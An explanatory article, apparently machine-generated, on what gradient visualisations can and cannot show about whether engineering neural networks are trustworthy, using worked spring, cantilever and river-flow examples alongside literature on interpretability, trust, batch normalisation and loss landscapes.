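# Does interpretability make neural networks trustworthy in engineering? What gradient visualisations can and cannot show

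## What makes a neural network a black box, and what would make it trustworthy?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A computer program sets the weights by fitting the function to examples that come with the right answer. Engineers use neural networks to detect cracks from photographs, forecast the load on a power grid, and replace simulations that take hours to run. Even when a network works well, its builders can rarely explain in ordinary terms how it gets from input to output, so people call it a black box.

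Interpretability is a loose term for attempts to make neural networks less of a black box. Many of these attempts start from a network's gradients, or derivatives, which are quick to compute and easy to visualise. Some engineers even argue that a system with computable gradients is not a black box. Whether a gradient visualisation gives a reason to rely on a network depends on which derivative it shows and on what "black box" and "trustworthy" mean.

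### Two weights and two gradients

The lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) treat training as curve fitting, which means choosing a function with free parameters and then looking for parameter values that match the data. A classifier of cats and dogs maps a colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, which is 30,000 numbers, to a 0 or a 1, but the mechanics are the same with one input and two weights.

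Suppose an engineer wants to predict how far a spring moves, in millimetres, under a load of x kilonewtons. The network multiplies the load by a weight w₁, replaces the result with zero if it is negative (a standard ingredient of neural networks), and multiplies what remains by a weight w₂:

f(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x)

Start with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5. The engineer has one measurement: a load of 2 kN moved the spring 3 mm. The network's output for that load is 1 mm. The *loss* is a number for how wrong this is, here half the squared error:

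L = ½(f(x) − 3)² = ½(1 − 3)² = 2

The derivative of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes and everything else stays put. The chain rule gives both:

∂L/∂w₁ = (f(x) − 3) · w₂ · x = (−2)(0.5)(2) = −2

∂L/∂w₂ = (f(x) − 3) · w₁x = (−2)(2) = −4

Both derivatives are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss. Gradient descent, the basic training method, moves each weight a small way against its derivative. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 1.2 and 0.9, the prediction rises to 2.16 mm and the loss falls to about 0.35. The program repeats the calculation until the derivatives are almost zero. Hanada compares this to letting a ball roll downhill in the dark, a little at a time. The ball may stop in a local dip rather than at the lowest point. Large networks train in much the same way, with millions or billions of weights and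 a loss averaged over many examples.

The pair (−2, −4) is the *training gradient*. The *input gradient* is the derivative of the output with respect to the load, with the weights held fixed, and does not involve the loss. For a positive load, it is w₁w₂, which is 0.5 at the start.

| | Training gradient | Input gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Derivative of | the loss | the output |
| With respect to | the weights | the input |
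| Requires the right answer | yes | no |
| Spring network at the start | (−2, −4) | 0.5 |
| Spring network once it fits the measurement | (0, 0) | 1.5 |

People confusingly use "gradient visualisation" for pictures of both the training gradient and the input gradient. A plot of the training gradient over time shows how strongly the data were driving changes in the weights, and can help an engineer notice that training has stalled. An image classifier's input gradient has one value per input number, so a program can lay it over the photograph as a *saliency map*, in which bright pixels mark where a small change would most alter the output.

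The bottom row of the table matters most. Successful training drives the training gradient towards zero regardless of what the network has learned. Hanada gives the example of dog photographs in which the huskies stand in snow. A network trained on them can learn the rule that snow means dog, and its training gradient can be as close to zero as it would be for a sound rule.

### Access, understanding and evidence

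*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a review, defines a black box as something whose inner mechanisms are unknown to the investigator. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a paper in the philosophy of science, adopts the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's distinction between models that are opaque to everybody because they are complex and models that are opaque only to outsiders because a company keeps them secret. Software that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend is opaque because it is proprietary, although its documentation suggests that it is not especially complex.

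Sharing a network's weights and gradients removes secrecy but does not obviously make the network's complexity easier to understand. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that, in training, designers may not understand how a network learns even with full access to the process, so lack of access cannot be the only cause of opacity. The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes opacity about *how* a network learns from opacity about *what* it has learned, and the two gradients correspond roughly to these two kinds.

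Even with a network as small as the spring network, someone can read every weight without understanding what the network does. One training run might end with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1.5, and another, from a different start, with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.5. The two networks give the same output for every load, because only the product of the weights matters. So someone who reads only that w₁ = 3 learns nothing about the spring. Understanding the network means seeing that it multiplies positive loads by 1.5. Working that out takes a minute of algebra with two weights, and may be infeasible with a billion.

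A load of −1 kN pulls the spring the other way. If the spring is linear, it moves −1.5 mm, but the network outputs 0. The model is wrong for half of its possible inputs, even though the engineer had complete access to it and understood it completely, the training gradient was zero, and the input gradient at the measured load was exactly the true stiffness of 1.5 mm per kN.

A single test with an upward load would have exposed the fault to someone who had never seen the weights. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* describes a view based on this intuition, that one can establish a black box's reliability without understanding its inner workings. This is usually done by measuring the network's error on a test set of examples that were not used in training. The test set only helps if it resembles the cases the network will be used for. The spring network would pass a test with only downward loads,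 despite its fault.

### What "interpretable" might mean

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) is the standard attempt to sort out the vocabulary. Lipton found that machine learning papers claimed their models were interpretable without agreeing on what that meant. He divides the meanings into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which covers whatever else one can extract from a model after training.

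Transparency comes at three levels. A model is *simulatable* if a person could work through every step from the input and weights to the prediction in reasonable time. The spring network easily meets this standard, but a linear model with thousands of inputs does not, so Lipton rejects the view that linear models are inherently interpretable and neural networks are not.

*Decomposability* means that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The spring network is simulatable but arguably not decomposable, because w₁ has no meaning on its own. Lipton adds that intuitive readings of single weights are fragile even in linear models. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

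*Algorithmic transparency* is about the training method. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep networks (those with many layers) and wrote that their training methods worked without anyone understanding how.

Post-hoc explanations, such as captions generated by a second model, lists of similar past cases, and saliency maps, do not address a model's mechanism. Lipton cautions that saliency maps are local, so changing one pixel may produce a very different map. People may also tune explanations until they are plausible but misleading. Lipton recommends that anyone who claims a model is interpretable define the term, and that anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation state its purpose and give evidence that it serves that purpose. Saying that a model's gradients can be computed meets neither requirement.

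### Trust and trustworthiness

Many papers justify interpretability as a route to trust, and Lipton asks what "trust" means. If it is just confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model is already trustworthy and interpretability adds nothing. Lipton says people ask for interpretations when the test score doesn't measure something they care about.

The best-known case is a model for predicting death from pneumonia, which assigned *lower* risk to patients who also had asthma. This pattern was correct in the records because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. Although the model was accurate on its data, it was unfit for deciding who needed treatment. If doctors had used it that way, asthma patients would have received less treatment and the pattern would no longer have held.

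Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system itself. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a critical review, finds that philosophers and psychologists agree on this distinction, and also agree that both depend on the situation or task. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) notes that a highly trustworthy party may fail to gain trust, while a less trustworthy one may still gain it.

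*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives the most usable definition for an engineer. It ties trustworthiness to a *contract*, a statement of what the model is supposed to do, so a model can be trustworthy only with respect to a particular contract. A person trusts the model if they believe it will fulfil the contract and they accept being vulnerable to its actions. If they perceive no risk, there is no trust. For a linear spring, the small network is trustworthy for the contract "predict the movement under downward loads" but not for "predict the movement under any load".

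The same paper calls trust *warranted* when the model's trustworthiness causes it. One can test this by imagining that someone damaged the model's ability to keep the contract, and asking whether the person's trust could change as a result. Suppose an engineer relies on a network solely because its saliency map looks sensible. If a damaged network would have produced an equally sensible map, the engineer's trust is unwarranted, even if this particular network is fine.

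### Intuition and verified explanation

Gradient drawings also make training feel comprehensible. An *intuition* about a learning process is a picture or story of why it behaves as it does, while a *verified explanation* is an account whose predictions have passed tests they could have failed. The two can feel identical to the person who holds them, as the history of a technique called batch normalisation shows.

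In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) reasoned that whenever training changes a network's earlier weights, the inputs to later layers shift, and those layers have to keep readjusting. They named this "internal covariate shift" and proposed to reduce it by rescaling the values inside the network, over each batch of examples, to a mean of zero and a variance of one. The network then learns a further scale and shift for each value. The method worked extremely well, allowing one image classifier to reach the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps.

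The method's success seemed to confirm this explanation. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) cites it as an example of speculation presented as explanation. The original paper never specified how to measure the shift, yet a later paper described the problem as well known.

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested whether batch normalisation helps training by keeping layer inputs steady. If it does, making the inputs unsteady again should remove the benefit. They added random noise after the normalisation, with a distribution that changed at every training step. The noisy networks trained almost as well as normalised networks without noise and much better than plain networks, although their layer inputs were less steady than those in the plain networks. The same amount of noise stopped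 a plain network from training. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) concludes that this explanation, the original motivation for batch normalisation, does not seem to be valid.

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that normalisation makes the loss surface smoother, so that the gradient changes less during a training step. This explanation is also easy to picture, and they supported it with measurements and theorems. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, then measured the smoothness over the distance that training moves in one step. One of the earlier comparisons had used a distance 30 times longer. At the real distance, their measure settled at 2 divided by the step size for networks both with and without normalisation. (On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature S, a step of size η multiplies the distance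 from the bottom by 1 − ηS, so once S exceeds 2/η each step overshoots by more than the last.) They found no evidence that normalisation smooths the path, at least when every step uses the full dataset, though the normalised networks still trained faster at every step size they compared. Engineers have used the technique throughout, although according to Hanada, why it helps is still under debate in 2026.

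In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) derived a differential equation for the smoothed path that the weights take during training, and compared its predictions with real runs. The predicted loss curves closely matched the smoothed real ones on several practical kinds of network. The derivation is informal, but a wrong equation's predictions would have visibly diverged from the data. The equation covers only training that uses the whole dataset at every step, which is rare in practice, and it doesn't explain why the curvature of the loss tends to rise during training.

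## Why do some engineers say neural networks are not black boxes?

Some people who use neural networks for engineering think the name "black box" is simply a mistake. Bhadeshia (2009), in *Neural Networks and Information in Materials Science*, writes out a small network as an equation and concludes that it is wrong to call it a black box. Bhadeshia is a metallurgist who uses networks like this one to predict the properties of steel:

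y = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + c, where hᵢ = tanh(wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + bᵢ)

The x's are inputs such as a steel's carbon content, y is a property such as its toughness, and tanh is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between −1 and 1. Each h is a *hidden unit*. Training sets the values of all the other letters. Bhadeshia takes "black box" to mean a magical instrument that gives no insight into how it converts inputs to outputs. The network doesn't fit that definition, because the equation shows that it converts them by adding up S-curves.

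Engineers also point out that networks have exact derivatives, that their inputs are often few and physically meaningful, and that engineering already depends on formulas that nobody derived from theory. These points are all true of some networks, but they support different conclusions.

### Reading the equation

Anyone who has the equation and its weights can reproduce a prediction, or confirm that the network running in a factory is the same one that passed its tests. But Bhadeshia concedes that the weights may be hard to interpret, because the effect of one input can depend on several others. He argues that this is not a limitation because it is easy to run the trained network, plot the predictions, and see how they vary with the inputs. This is good advice, but it would work equally well if the equation and weights were hidden, so it does not support the argument that having them stops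 a network from being a black box.

In *Why do some people hate neural networks/deep learning?*, machine learning researcher Raschka doubts that networks are black boxes, arguing that backpropagation (the chain-rule calculation of the training gradient) is easier to explain than some rival methods. That may be so, but backpropagation explains only how a network learns, not what it has learned.

### Checking derivatives against a beam

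A computer can calculate the derivatives of an explicit equation exactly. *NeuralSens*, by Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, provides software that does this for small networks, so that engineers can see how much each input matters. The argument from derivatives is strongest when the engineer already knows what the derivatives should be.

A cantilever is a beam with one end in a wall. A load F on the free end moves the tip by

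δ = FL³ / (3EI)

where L is the beam's length, E is the stiffness of the material, and I describes how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending. Suppose an engineer trains a *surrogate model*, a fast network that stands in for a slow simulation, to predict δ from these four inputs. The input gradient has four components in four different units. To compare them, multiply each derivative by its input and divide by the output. For length, this gives

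(∂δ/∂L) · (L/δ) = (FL²/EI) · (3EI/FL²) = 3

so a beam that is 1% longer bends about 3% more. For a steel beam whose tip moves 4 mm, the correct values are:

| Input | Value | Derivative of the deflection | Percentage sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Load F | 1.2 kN | 3.33 mm per kN | 1 |
| Length L | 2 m | 6 mm per m | 3 |
| Material stiffness E | 200 GPa | −0.02 mm per GPa | −1 |
| Cross-section I | 400 cm⁴ | −0.01 mm per cm⁴ | −1 |

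The check can catch a fault that an ordinary test set misses. Suppose every beam in the data is a solid bar 48 mm wide, with a depth of one twentieth of its length. I is then proportional to the cube of the depth, and so to L³, which cancels the L³ in the formula. A network that ignores both length and cross-section can then predict every deflection perfectly, in the training data and in any test set from the same catalogue. Anyone who knows the formula will see that the network's percentage sensitivities of 1, 0, −1 and 0 are wrong. If a designer makes the 2 m beam 10% longer without making it deeper, the tip will move 5.3 mm, but the network will still predict 4 mm.

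If the four sensitivities were correct at every point in the design range, the network would equal the formula up to a constant factor, and one measured deflection would determine that factor. In practice, the engineer checks only a finite number of points. The formula is also less accurate for short, thick beams, because the material shears as well as bends. The true sensitivity to length there falls below 3, so a network that still gave 3 would be wrong.

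The check is useful when the network covers complicated structures that include simple beams as a special case, because nobody needs a surrogate for a problem that a one-line formula solves. *Deep Learning in Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) recommends that, if a method does badly on a one-dimensional problem, engineers understand why before they trust it on three-dimensional problems, where such validation is nearly impossible.

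In *Sobolev neural network with residual weighting as a surrogate*, Kilicsoy, Liedmann and colleagues (2024) train surrogates for mechanics problems on known sensitivities as well as the usual outputs. This seems sensible, but it means that correct sensitivities at the training points are no longer independent evidence that the network is sound.

"Exact" here means exact for the network, which may differ from the beam. An error in the predicted deflection that never exceeds 1%, but rises and falls with every 2% change in length, would make the sensitivity to length swing between about 0 and 6. Outside the data, the derivatives can be almost arbitrary. Bhadeshia gives two curves that pass through the same three points:

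y = x + 2 and y = −x³/44 + 3x²/11 + 34/11

A straight line and a cubic can both give 4, 6 and 8 at x = 2, 4 and 6. At x = 10, the line has a slope of 1 and the cubic has a slope of about −1.4. Each slope is exact for its own curve, but the three points are not enough to determine which is right. Bhadeshia's remedy is to fit many models and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. In *Advanced Methods in Neural Networks-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, a chapter on civil engineering, Cao, Alkayem and colleagues similarly warn that sensitivities from a single trained network are unstable.

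### From rivers to camera images

Most engineering problems have no formula as complete as the cantilever's, but engineers may still know which way an output should move when an input changes. Mount, Dawson and Abrahart (2013), in *Legitimising data-driven models*, used this kind of knowledge to answer the complaint that river-forecasting networks are black boxes. They trained four networks, with two to five hidden units, to predict the flow of the River Ouse at Skelton in Yorkshire from the previous day's flow in three tributaries. They calculated the percentage sensitivities for each of about 10,000 days.

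The networks were almost equal on the usual measures of error. On the validation data, the typical (root-mean-square) error was 21.94 m³/s with two hidden units and 21.58 with five. Their sensitivities differed much more. With four or five units, the sensitivities scattered widely at moderate and high flows, which suggests that the networks were fitting noise. With three, some were negative, meaning that more water in a tributary lowered the forecast downstream. Mount and colleagues preferred the network with two units, despite its slightly larger error.

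This is good evidence that derivatives can reveal things a test score does not show. However, even the preferred network's forecasts barely depended on the River Swale, which typically supplies about 40% of the flow at Skelton. The likely reason is that the tributaries rise and fall together, as length and depth do in the beam catalogue, so the network can forecast adequately without one of them. Its forecasts might be less accurate if rain fell only on the Swale's catchment.

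Named, physical inputs help less when there are many of them. Bhadeshia describes a network for predicting the strength of hot-rolled steel with 108 input variables, including the chemical composition and the temperature at each stage of rolling. Plotting the output against every pair of inputs would take 5,778 plots, each with the other 106 inputs fixed at chosen values. Bhadeshia also says that interactions may involve more than two inputs.

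With camera images, engineers don't even know whether a given derivative should be positive or negative. No handbook gives the correct derivative of a crack detector's output with respect to the green value of one pixel, because that pixel might show concrete in one photograph and sky in the next. An engineer can draw all 30,000 derivatives of a small photograph and judge whether the bright ones fall on the crack, but the map shows only where the pixels the network uses are, not what the network does with them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows saliency maps for a photograph of a husky that look essentially the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

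The arguments from derivatives and meaningful inputs apply very well to surrogates for well-understood physics, fairly well to process models with a few measured inputs, and hardly at all to networks that take images as input.

### Formulas that nobody derived

Engineers happily use equations whose constants come from data. Bhadeshia's example is the heat capacity of a material at temperature T, which people who calculate phase diagrams write as

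C = w₁ + w₂T + w₃T² + w₄/T²

Bhadeshia and Sourmail, in *Neural Networks*, a lecture for materials students, give a formula for the temperature in °C at which a certain reaction starts in steel: 830 − 270C − 37Ni − 70Cr, where C, Ni and Cr are the weight percentages of carbon, nickel and chromium. The numbers in it are constants fitted to data, and users understand that the formula is risky outside the range of that data. If engineers accept such formulas, the argument goes, they have no reason to reject a neural network for being empirical.

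I think that much is right.

However, a user can foresee the steel formula's behaviour more easily than a network's. In the steel formula, 1% more nickel lowers the temperature by 37 °C, whatever else is in the steel. No single weight in a network has such a fixed meaning, and it is hard to tell from the weights where predictions outside the data will go wrong. Chemical Code, a blog on process simulation, suggests that choosing a physical model is like taking a trained network in which someone has already set certain weights to zero. But the engineer has physical reasons for those zeros, and fitting a network only to data does not provide such reasons.

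Thuerey, Holl and colleagues (2021), in *Physics-based Deep Learning*, compare networks with numerical simulation. They attribute the black-box view mostly to hearsay and describe networks as another set of numerical tools. They point out that people distrusted numerical solvers around 1950 because small errors could grow until they ruined the answer. Researchers now understand these instabilities well, and engineers use solvers widely. The comparison is a fair reason to expect progress but a weaker reason to rely on a network now, because engineers came to trust solvers after researchers understood how they fail.

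The same book gives an example of a fully inspectable network that fails badly. The task is to find a number whose square is x. Thuerey and colleagues trained a network with one input and 141 adjustable numbers on examples that used the positive and negative square roots at random. Its answers were close to zero for every x, because the average of √x and −√x minimises the squared error. Without interpreting any weights, they used their knowledge of the problem to change the loss so that it compared the square of the answer with x. The same kind of network then learned one of the two roots fairly well, except near zero. They warn that predictions of real flows can fail in the same way. Smoke above a candle may veer left or right, and a network trained on both cases may predict a straight plume that never occurs.

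### Access without understanding

So an engineer can have a network's equation without having a reason to believe its output. Philosophers usually describe this gap with a term from Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not know everything in the process that bears on whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque if human limits make it impossible to know all of that.

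Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that this knowledge requires both access to the steps and the ability to survey them, which means checking them all in a finite time. Bhadeshia's equation provides access, and a patient reader could also survey the arithmetic of a small steel network. But at one multiplication a second, following a single pass through a network with a billion weights would take nearly 32 years.

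Even a complete survey would show only that the computer did the arithmetic correctly. Each step in a conventional beam simulation carries out part of an equation that engineers have independent reasons to believe, whereas a step in a network might multiply by 0.37 because that value reduced the loss. A survey of the spring network in the previous section would find no arithmetic errors, yet the network is wrong for upward loads.

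Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, however, and Durán and Formanek note that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans. An engineer who rejects neural networks only because they are opaque would also have to reject large finite-element simulations. Opacity alone therefore cannot settle whether to trust a network.

### Using a simpler model

Rudin recommends avoiding black boxes in high-stakes decisions and using models that people can understand from the start. An *inherently interpretable* model has a constrained form, such as a short list of rules or a function whose output never falls when a certain input rises. A river model with the second constraint could never lower its forecast because a tributary was higher.

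She mainly objects to keeping the black box and building a second model to explain it. If the explanation matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user may not know when. This objection does not apply directly to a gradient, which is an exact property of the network, but it does apply when someone uses the gradient at one point to explain what the network does elsewhere.

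Rudin also denies that simpler models must be less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful quantities. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy data, including accounting records for cables from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data and drop false assumptions, which improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did. The most accurate models they found used only a few meaningful features.

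One difficulty for the argument from meaningful inputs is that engineers may not need a neural network in the settings where they can most easily make sense of one. The river study partly supports this. When Mount and colleagues predicted the flow at Skelton from its own flow on the three previous days, a simple linear regression had a typical error of 21.69 m³/s on the validation data, against at least 26.25 m³/s for the networks, although the networks did better at low flows. With the tributaries as inputs, the networks beat the regression on every measure. It is therefore sensible to build the simple model too and compare them, which takes little work.

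Rudin's case is weakest for images, as she partly acknowledges. Deep networks have brought major gains in computer vision, and interpretability is much harder to define there. She argues that designers can still build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but a crack detector cannot be written as a few simple rules about pixels.

### Relying on a model without understanding it

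Durán and Formanek accept opacity and look for other reasons to trust results. They adapt *reliabilism*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine, which the drinker doesn't have to understand. A good cup from an unreliable machine is luck, but if the machine is reliable, the next cup is more likely to be good too.

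Goldman's original view does not require a person to have reasons for thinking the process reliable. Durán and Formanek do require this of researchers, and they list four sources of such reasons:

- verification, which checks that a program correctly solves its mathematical model, and validation, which compares the results with the real world
- robustness analysis, which asks whether substantially different models give the same result
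- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself

Durán and Formanek developed the list for simulations and say that much of it extends to other uses of computers, if suitable methods exist. Only some of it applies easily to neural networks. A surrogate's output can be compared with a simulation, but a crack detector has no underlying equations, so there is little to verify in their sense. Robustness is also harder to establish than it looks. An engineer could retrain the beam network ten times from different starting weights and get ten networks that agree on every beam in the catalogue, because they all learned from the same data. Durán and Formanek want the models to differ in structure, but for networks, using different data seems just as important.

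The espresso machine, too, is reliable only while it gets the same sort of beans. For the beam network, even a longer beam of the same depth is a different case. Reliabilism is therefore a good answer to the demand that engineers understand every model they use, but it requires them to show that a model is reliable through testing, formal verification and monitoring.

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, questions the demand for interpretable models. Like Lipton, she finds the vocabulary imprecise. She also argues that people who focus on interpretability mistake one possible solution for the problem. She thinks they should discuss what they want interpretability for, because there may be other ways to achieve those goals.

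Engineers want interpretability for several purposes. *Toward Generalizable Graph Learning for 3D Engineering AI* (2026) argues that accuracy alone is not enough in structural and fluid simulation, because engineers must know which regions or flow patterns influence a prediction before they can trust it in a design review. A second simulation might be better than an explanation for catching a bad prediction. But engineers deciding what to redesign get little help from an accurate number unless they have some idea of what produced it.

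One of Bhadeshia's own cases involves both choosing an alloy and explaining its toughness. Metallurgists had long believed that nickel makes steel tougher, yet early welds with a lot of nickel were brittle and nobody knew why. A neural network predicted that, at high concentrations, nickel helps only when there is little manganese. Researchers made three welds with different amounts of the two metals, and tests confirmed the prediction. That was enough to choose a better alloy, but Bhadeshia acknowledges that the network gave no mechanism. The researchers found one by examining the metal, where high nickel and manganese together had produced coarse plates that do little to deflect a crack.

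## What do gradient pictures of training show?

Plots of the training gradient mainly help engineers find out why training is going badly. Engineers can read them without knowing how the output should respond to each input.

### Gradient norms and histograms

A large network's training gradient has one number per weight, which is too many to read. The *gradient norm* reduces them to a single number, the square root of the sum of their squares. At the start, the spring network's gradient is (−2, −4) and its norm is √20, or about 4.5. After one training step, the gradient is about (−1.5, −2.0) and its norm is 2.5. Engineers plot the norm against the step number to monitor long training runs.

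The norm combines all the layers into one number. A *gradient histogram* shows how many of one layer's derivatives fall into each range of values at one moment. A narrow spike at zero means that small changes to that layer's weights would barely change the loss. Either the layer has little left to learn or something is blocking the gradient signal, and the histogram alone doesn't show which. If the loss is still high, a blockage is more likely.

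### Vanishing gradients

One kind of blockage follows directly from the chain rule. Many early networks used the *sigmoid*, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The slope of the sigmoid σ(z) is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). The two factors add up to 1, so their product is largest when both are one half, and the slope is at most 0.25.

Now connect ten layers in a chain, with one sigmoid in each and every weight equal to 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to the first weight contains all ten slopes multiplied together, and their product is at most

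0.25¹⁰ = 1 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.00000095

The derivative for the last weight contains only one slope, so the last layer can learn at a reasonable rate while the first barely changes, and the histograms get narrower from the last layer to the first. At best, weights of 4 could cancel the shrinkage, but large weights also tend to push the sigmoids towards their flat ends, where the slope is almost zero. The spring network uses max(0, z), which avoids this problem for positive inputs because its slope there is 1.

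### What a healthy curve looks like

Gradient curves can take different shapes in healthy training, so a rising curve for one layer is not in itself a fault. In the small networks of *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (2026), the gradient norm falls steadily throughout training. *Insights from Gradient Dynamics* (2025) reports that the spread of the gradients across whole image classifiers also falls steadily, although the spread in single layers may rise or vary irregularly.

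Even the overall gradient norm can rise in long runs. In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, Defazio (2025) studied a small language model whose gradient norm more than doubled towards the end. Defazio traced the rise to the interaction of three ordinary training settings, though an engineer might mistake it for instability.

*Weight decay* shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Normalisation makes a layer's output independent of the overall size of its weights, so the gradient is at right angles to the weight vector and each step makes that vector longer. With step size γ and decay rate λ, a step adds γ² × (gradient norm)² to the squared length, and decay removes about 2γλ × (weight norm)². The two balance when

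gradient norm / weight norm = √(2λ/γ)

The third setting is the step size schedule, which usually lowers the step size towards zero at the end of training. When the step size falls to a hundredth of its earlier value, the balancing ratio rises tenfold, although the real ratio lags behind. If this explanation is right, reducing the decay rate in proportion to the step size should remove the rise. In the language model, this change removed most of the rise, and the loss was also lower. In an image classifier, it removed the sudden rise at the end but not a slow rise over the whole run, which Defazio does not explain.

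### Loss landscapes

A *loss landscape* plot shows the loss as a height above the weights. The spring network has only two weights, so a plot can show its whole landscape. When both weights are positive, the loss is ½(2w₁w₂ − 3)², and the lowest points form a curved valley where w₁w₂ = 1.5.

With a million weights, one can draw only a slice. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, start from the trained weights θ and choose two random directions, δ and η, each of which has one number per weight. They then calculate

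f(a, b) = L(θ + aδ + bη)

over a grid of values of a and b. Their best-known pictures show a 56-layer image classifier with and without *skip connections*, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. The surface is a smooth bowl with them and jagged without them. This fits the practical experience that very deep networks are hard to train without skip connections, and Li and colleagues could not train a 156-layer version at all.

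A slice can look much simpler than the full landscape, because its curvature is a weighted average of the curvatures in all directions. Suppose a loss curves upwards by 1 in 99 directions and downwards by 10 in one other. The average curvature is 0.89, so nearly every random slice looks like a bowl, yet the point at the centre isn't a minimum. Li and colleagues checked for this by calculating the most negative and most positive curvatures at each point of their plots. The regions that looked smooth had very little negative curvature, so their appearance wasn't misleading in this way.

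Random slices also show almost none of the weights' movement during training, because two random directions in a space of a million dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.0008. The path looks aimless on such a slice. Li and colleagues got better pictures by choosing the two directions in which the weights had moved most. These directions accounted for 40% to 90% of the variation in the path.

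### Sharpness and new inputs

Many researchers have suspected that a network in a wide, flat valley will do better on new inputs than one in a sharp valley, because small errors in its weights matter less. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) found a basic problem with this idea in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. In a network built from max(0, z), multiplying one layer's weights by any positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number changes the sharpness without changing any output.

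For the spring network with its one measurement at 2 kN, the steepest curvature at the bottom of the valley is 4(w₁² + w₂²):

| w₁ | w₂ | Prediction at 2 kN | Steepest curvature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 mm | 13 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 mm | 37 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 3 mm | 3,600 |

The three networks give the same output at every load, so they must do equally well on new inputs. Dinh and colleagues prove that one can make the steepest curvature arbitrarily large in this way.

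The rescaling also affects gradient histograms. If a second test at 2 kN gave 3.2 mm, the gradient for that measurement would be (−0.6, −0.4) in the first network and (−0.2, −1.2) in the second. The first layer would seem to need more training in the first network than in the second, although both networks make the same error.

Sharpness still matters for training. With a step size of 0.1, the curvature limit described earlier is 20, so gradient descent could settle at the first pair of weights but not at the second. An engineer choosing a step size needs to know this, but it has nothing to do with how well the network describes the spring.

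Li and colleagues found the same problem in real networks. They trained a nine-layer image classifier in batches of either 128 or 8,192 images. The small-batch solution looked flat and the large-batch solution looked sharp without weight decay, but adding weight decay reversed this. The small-batch network did better on new images in both cases, and the apparent sharpness mostly reflected the size of the weights.

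Their remedy, *filter normalisation*, scales each part of a random direction to the size of the weights it changes. In the spring network, this means changing each weight by a percentage. Raising both weights by 10% raises the prediction by 21% for every row of the table, so the three plots would match. In their experiments with this method, flatter solutions did have lower test errors. But *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) reports that the plotted values still become extremely large for some networks, because the method limits how much the weights change but not how much the layers' outputs change.

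Even flatness that doesn't depend on scaling is weak evidence of how well a network will perform on new data. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied small two-layer networks in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. In some settings, flatness provably led to good performance on new data, but in others some of the flattest networks performed badly. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) describes artificial tasks in which both sharp and flat networks perform perfectly on new data.

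A simpler reason for caution about all these pictures is that they usually come from the training examples alone. Li and colleagues note that training often reaches almost zero loss even when the labels are random. Such a network has learned nothing that could help it label new images. The beam network that ignored length would also have looked healthy in training. A healthy training picture is therefore not, by itself, evidence of how a model will behave on new inputs.

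### Networks that learn from an equation

Gradient pictures of training have been most useful to engineers working on *physics-informed neural networks*. Such a network takes a position, and often a time, as input and outputs the value of a physical quantity at that point. Its loss penalises outputs that violate a known equation, so it can learn with few or no measurements.

Take a metal rod with one end at 20 °C and the other at 80 °C. Once the temperature is steady, its second derivative along the rod is zero, and the right answer is a straight line from 20 to 80. But a network that outputs 50 °C everywhere also satisfies the equation perfectly, despite being wrong by 30 °C at both ends. The loss therefore needs two terms:

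loss = equation loss + boundary loss

The program uses both kinds of gradient. It differentiates the output with respect to position to check whether the network satisfies the equation, then differentiates the loss with respect to the weights to train the network.

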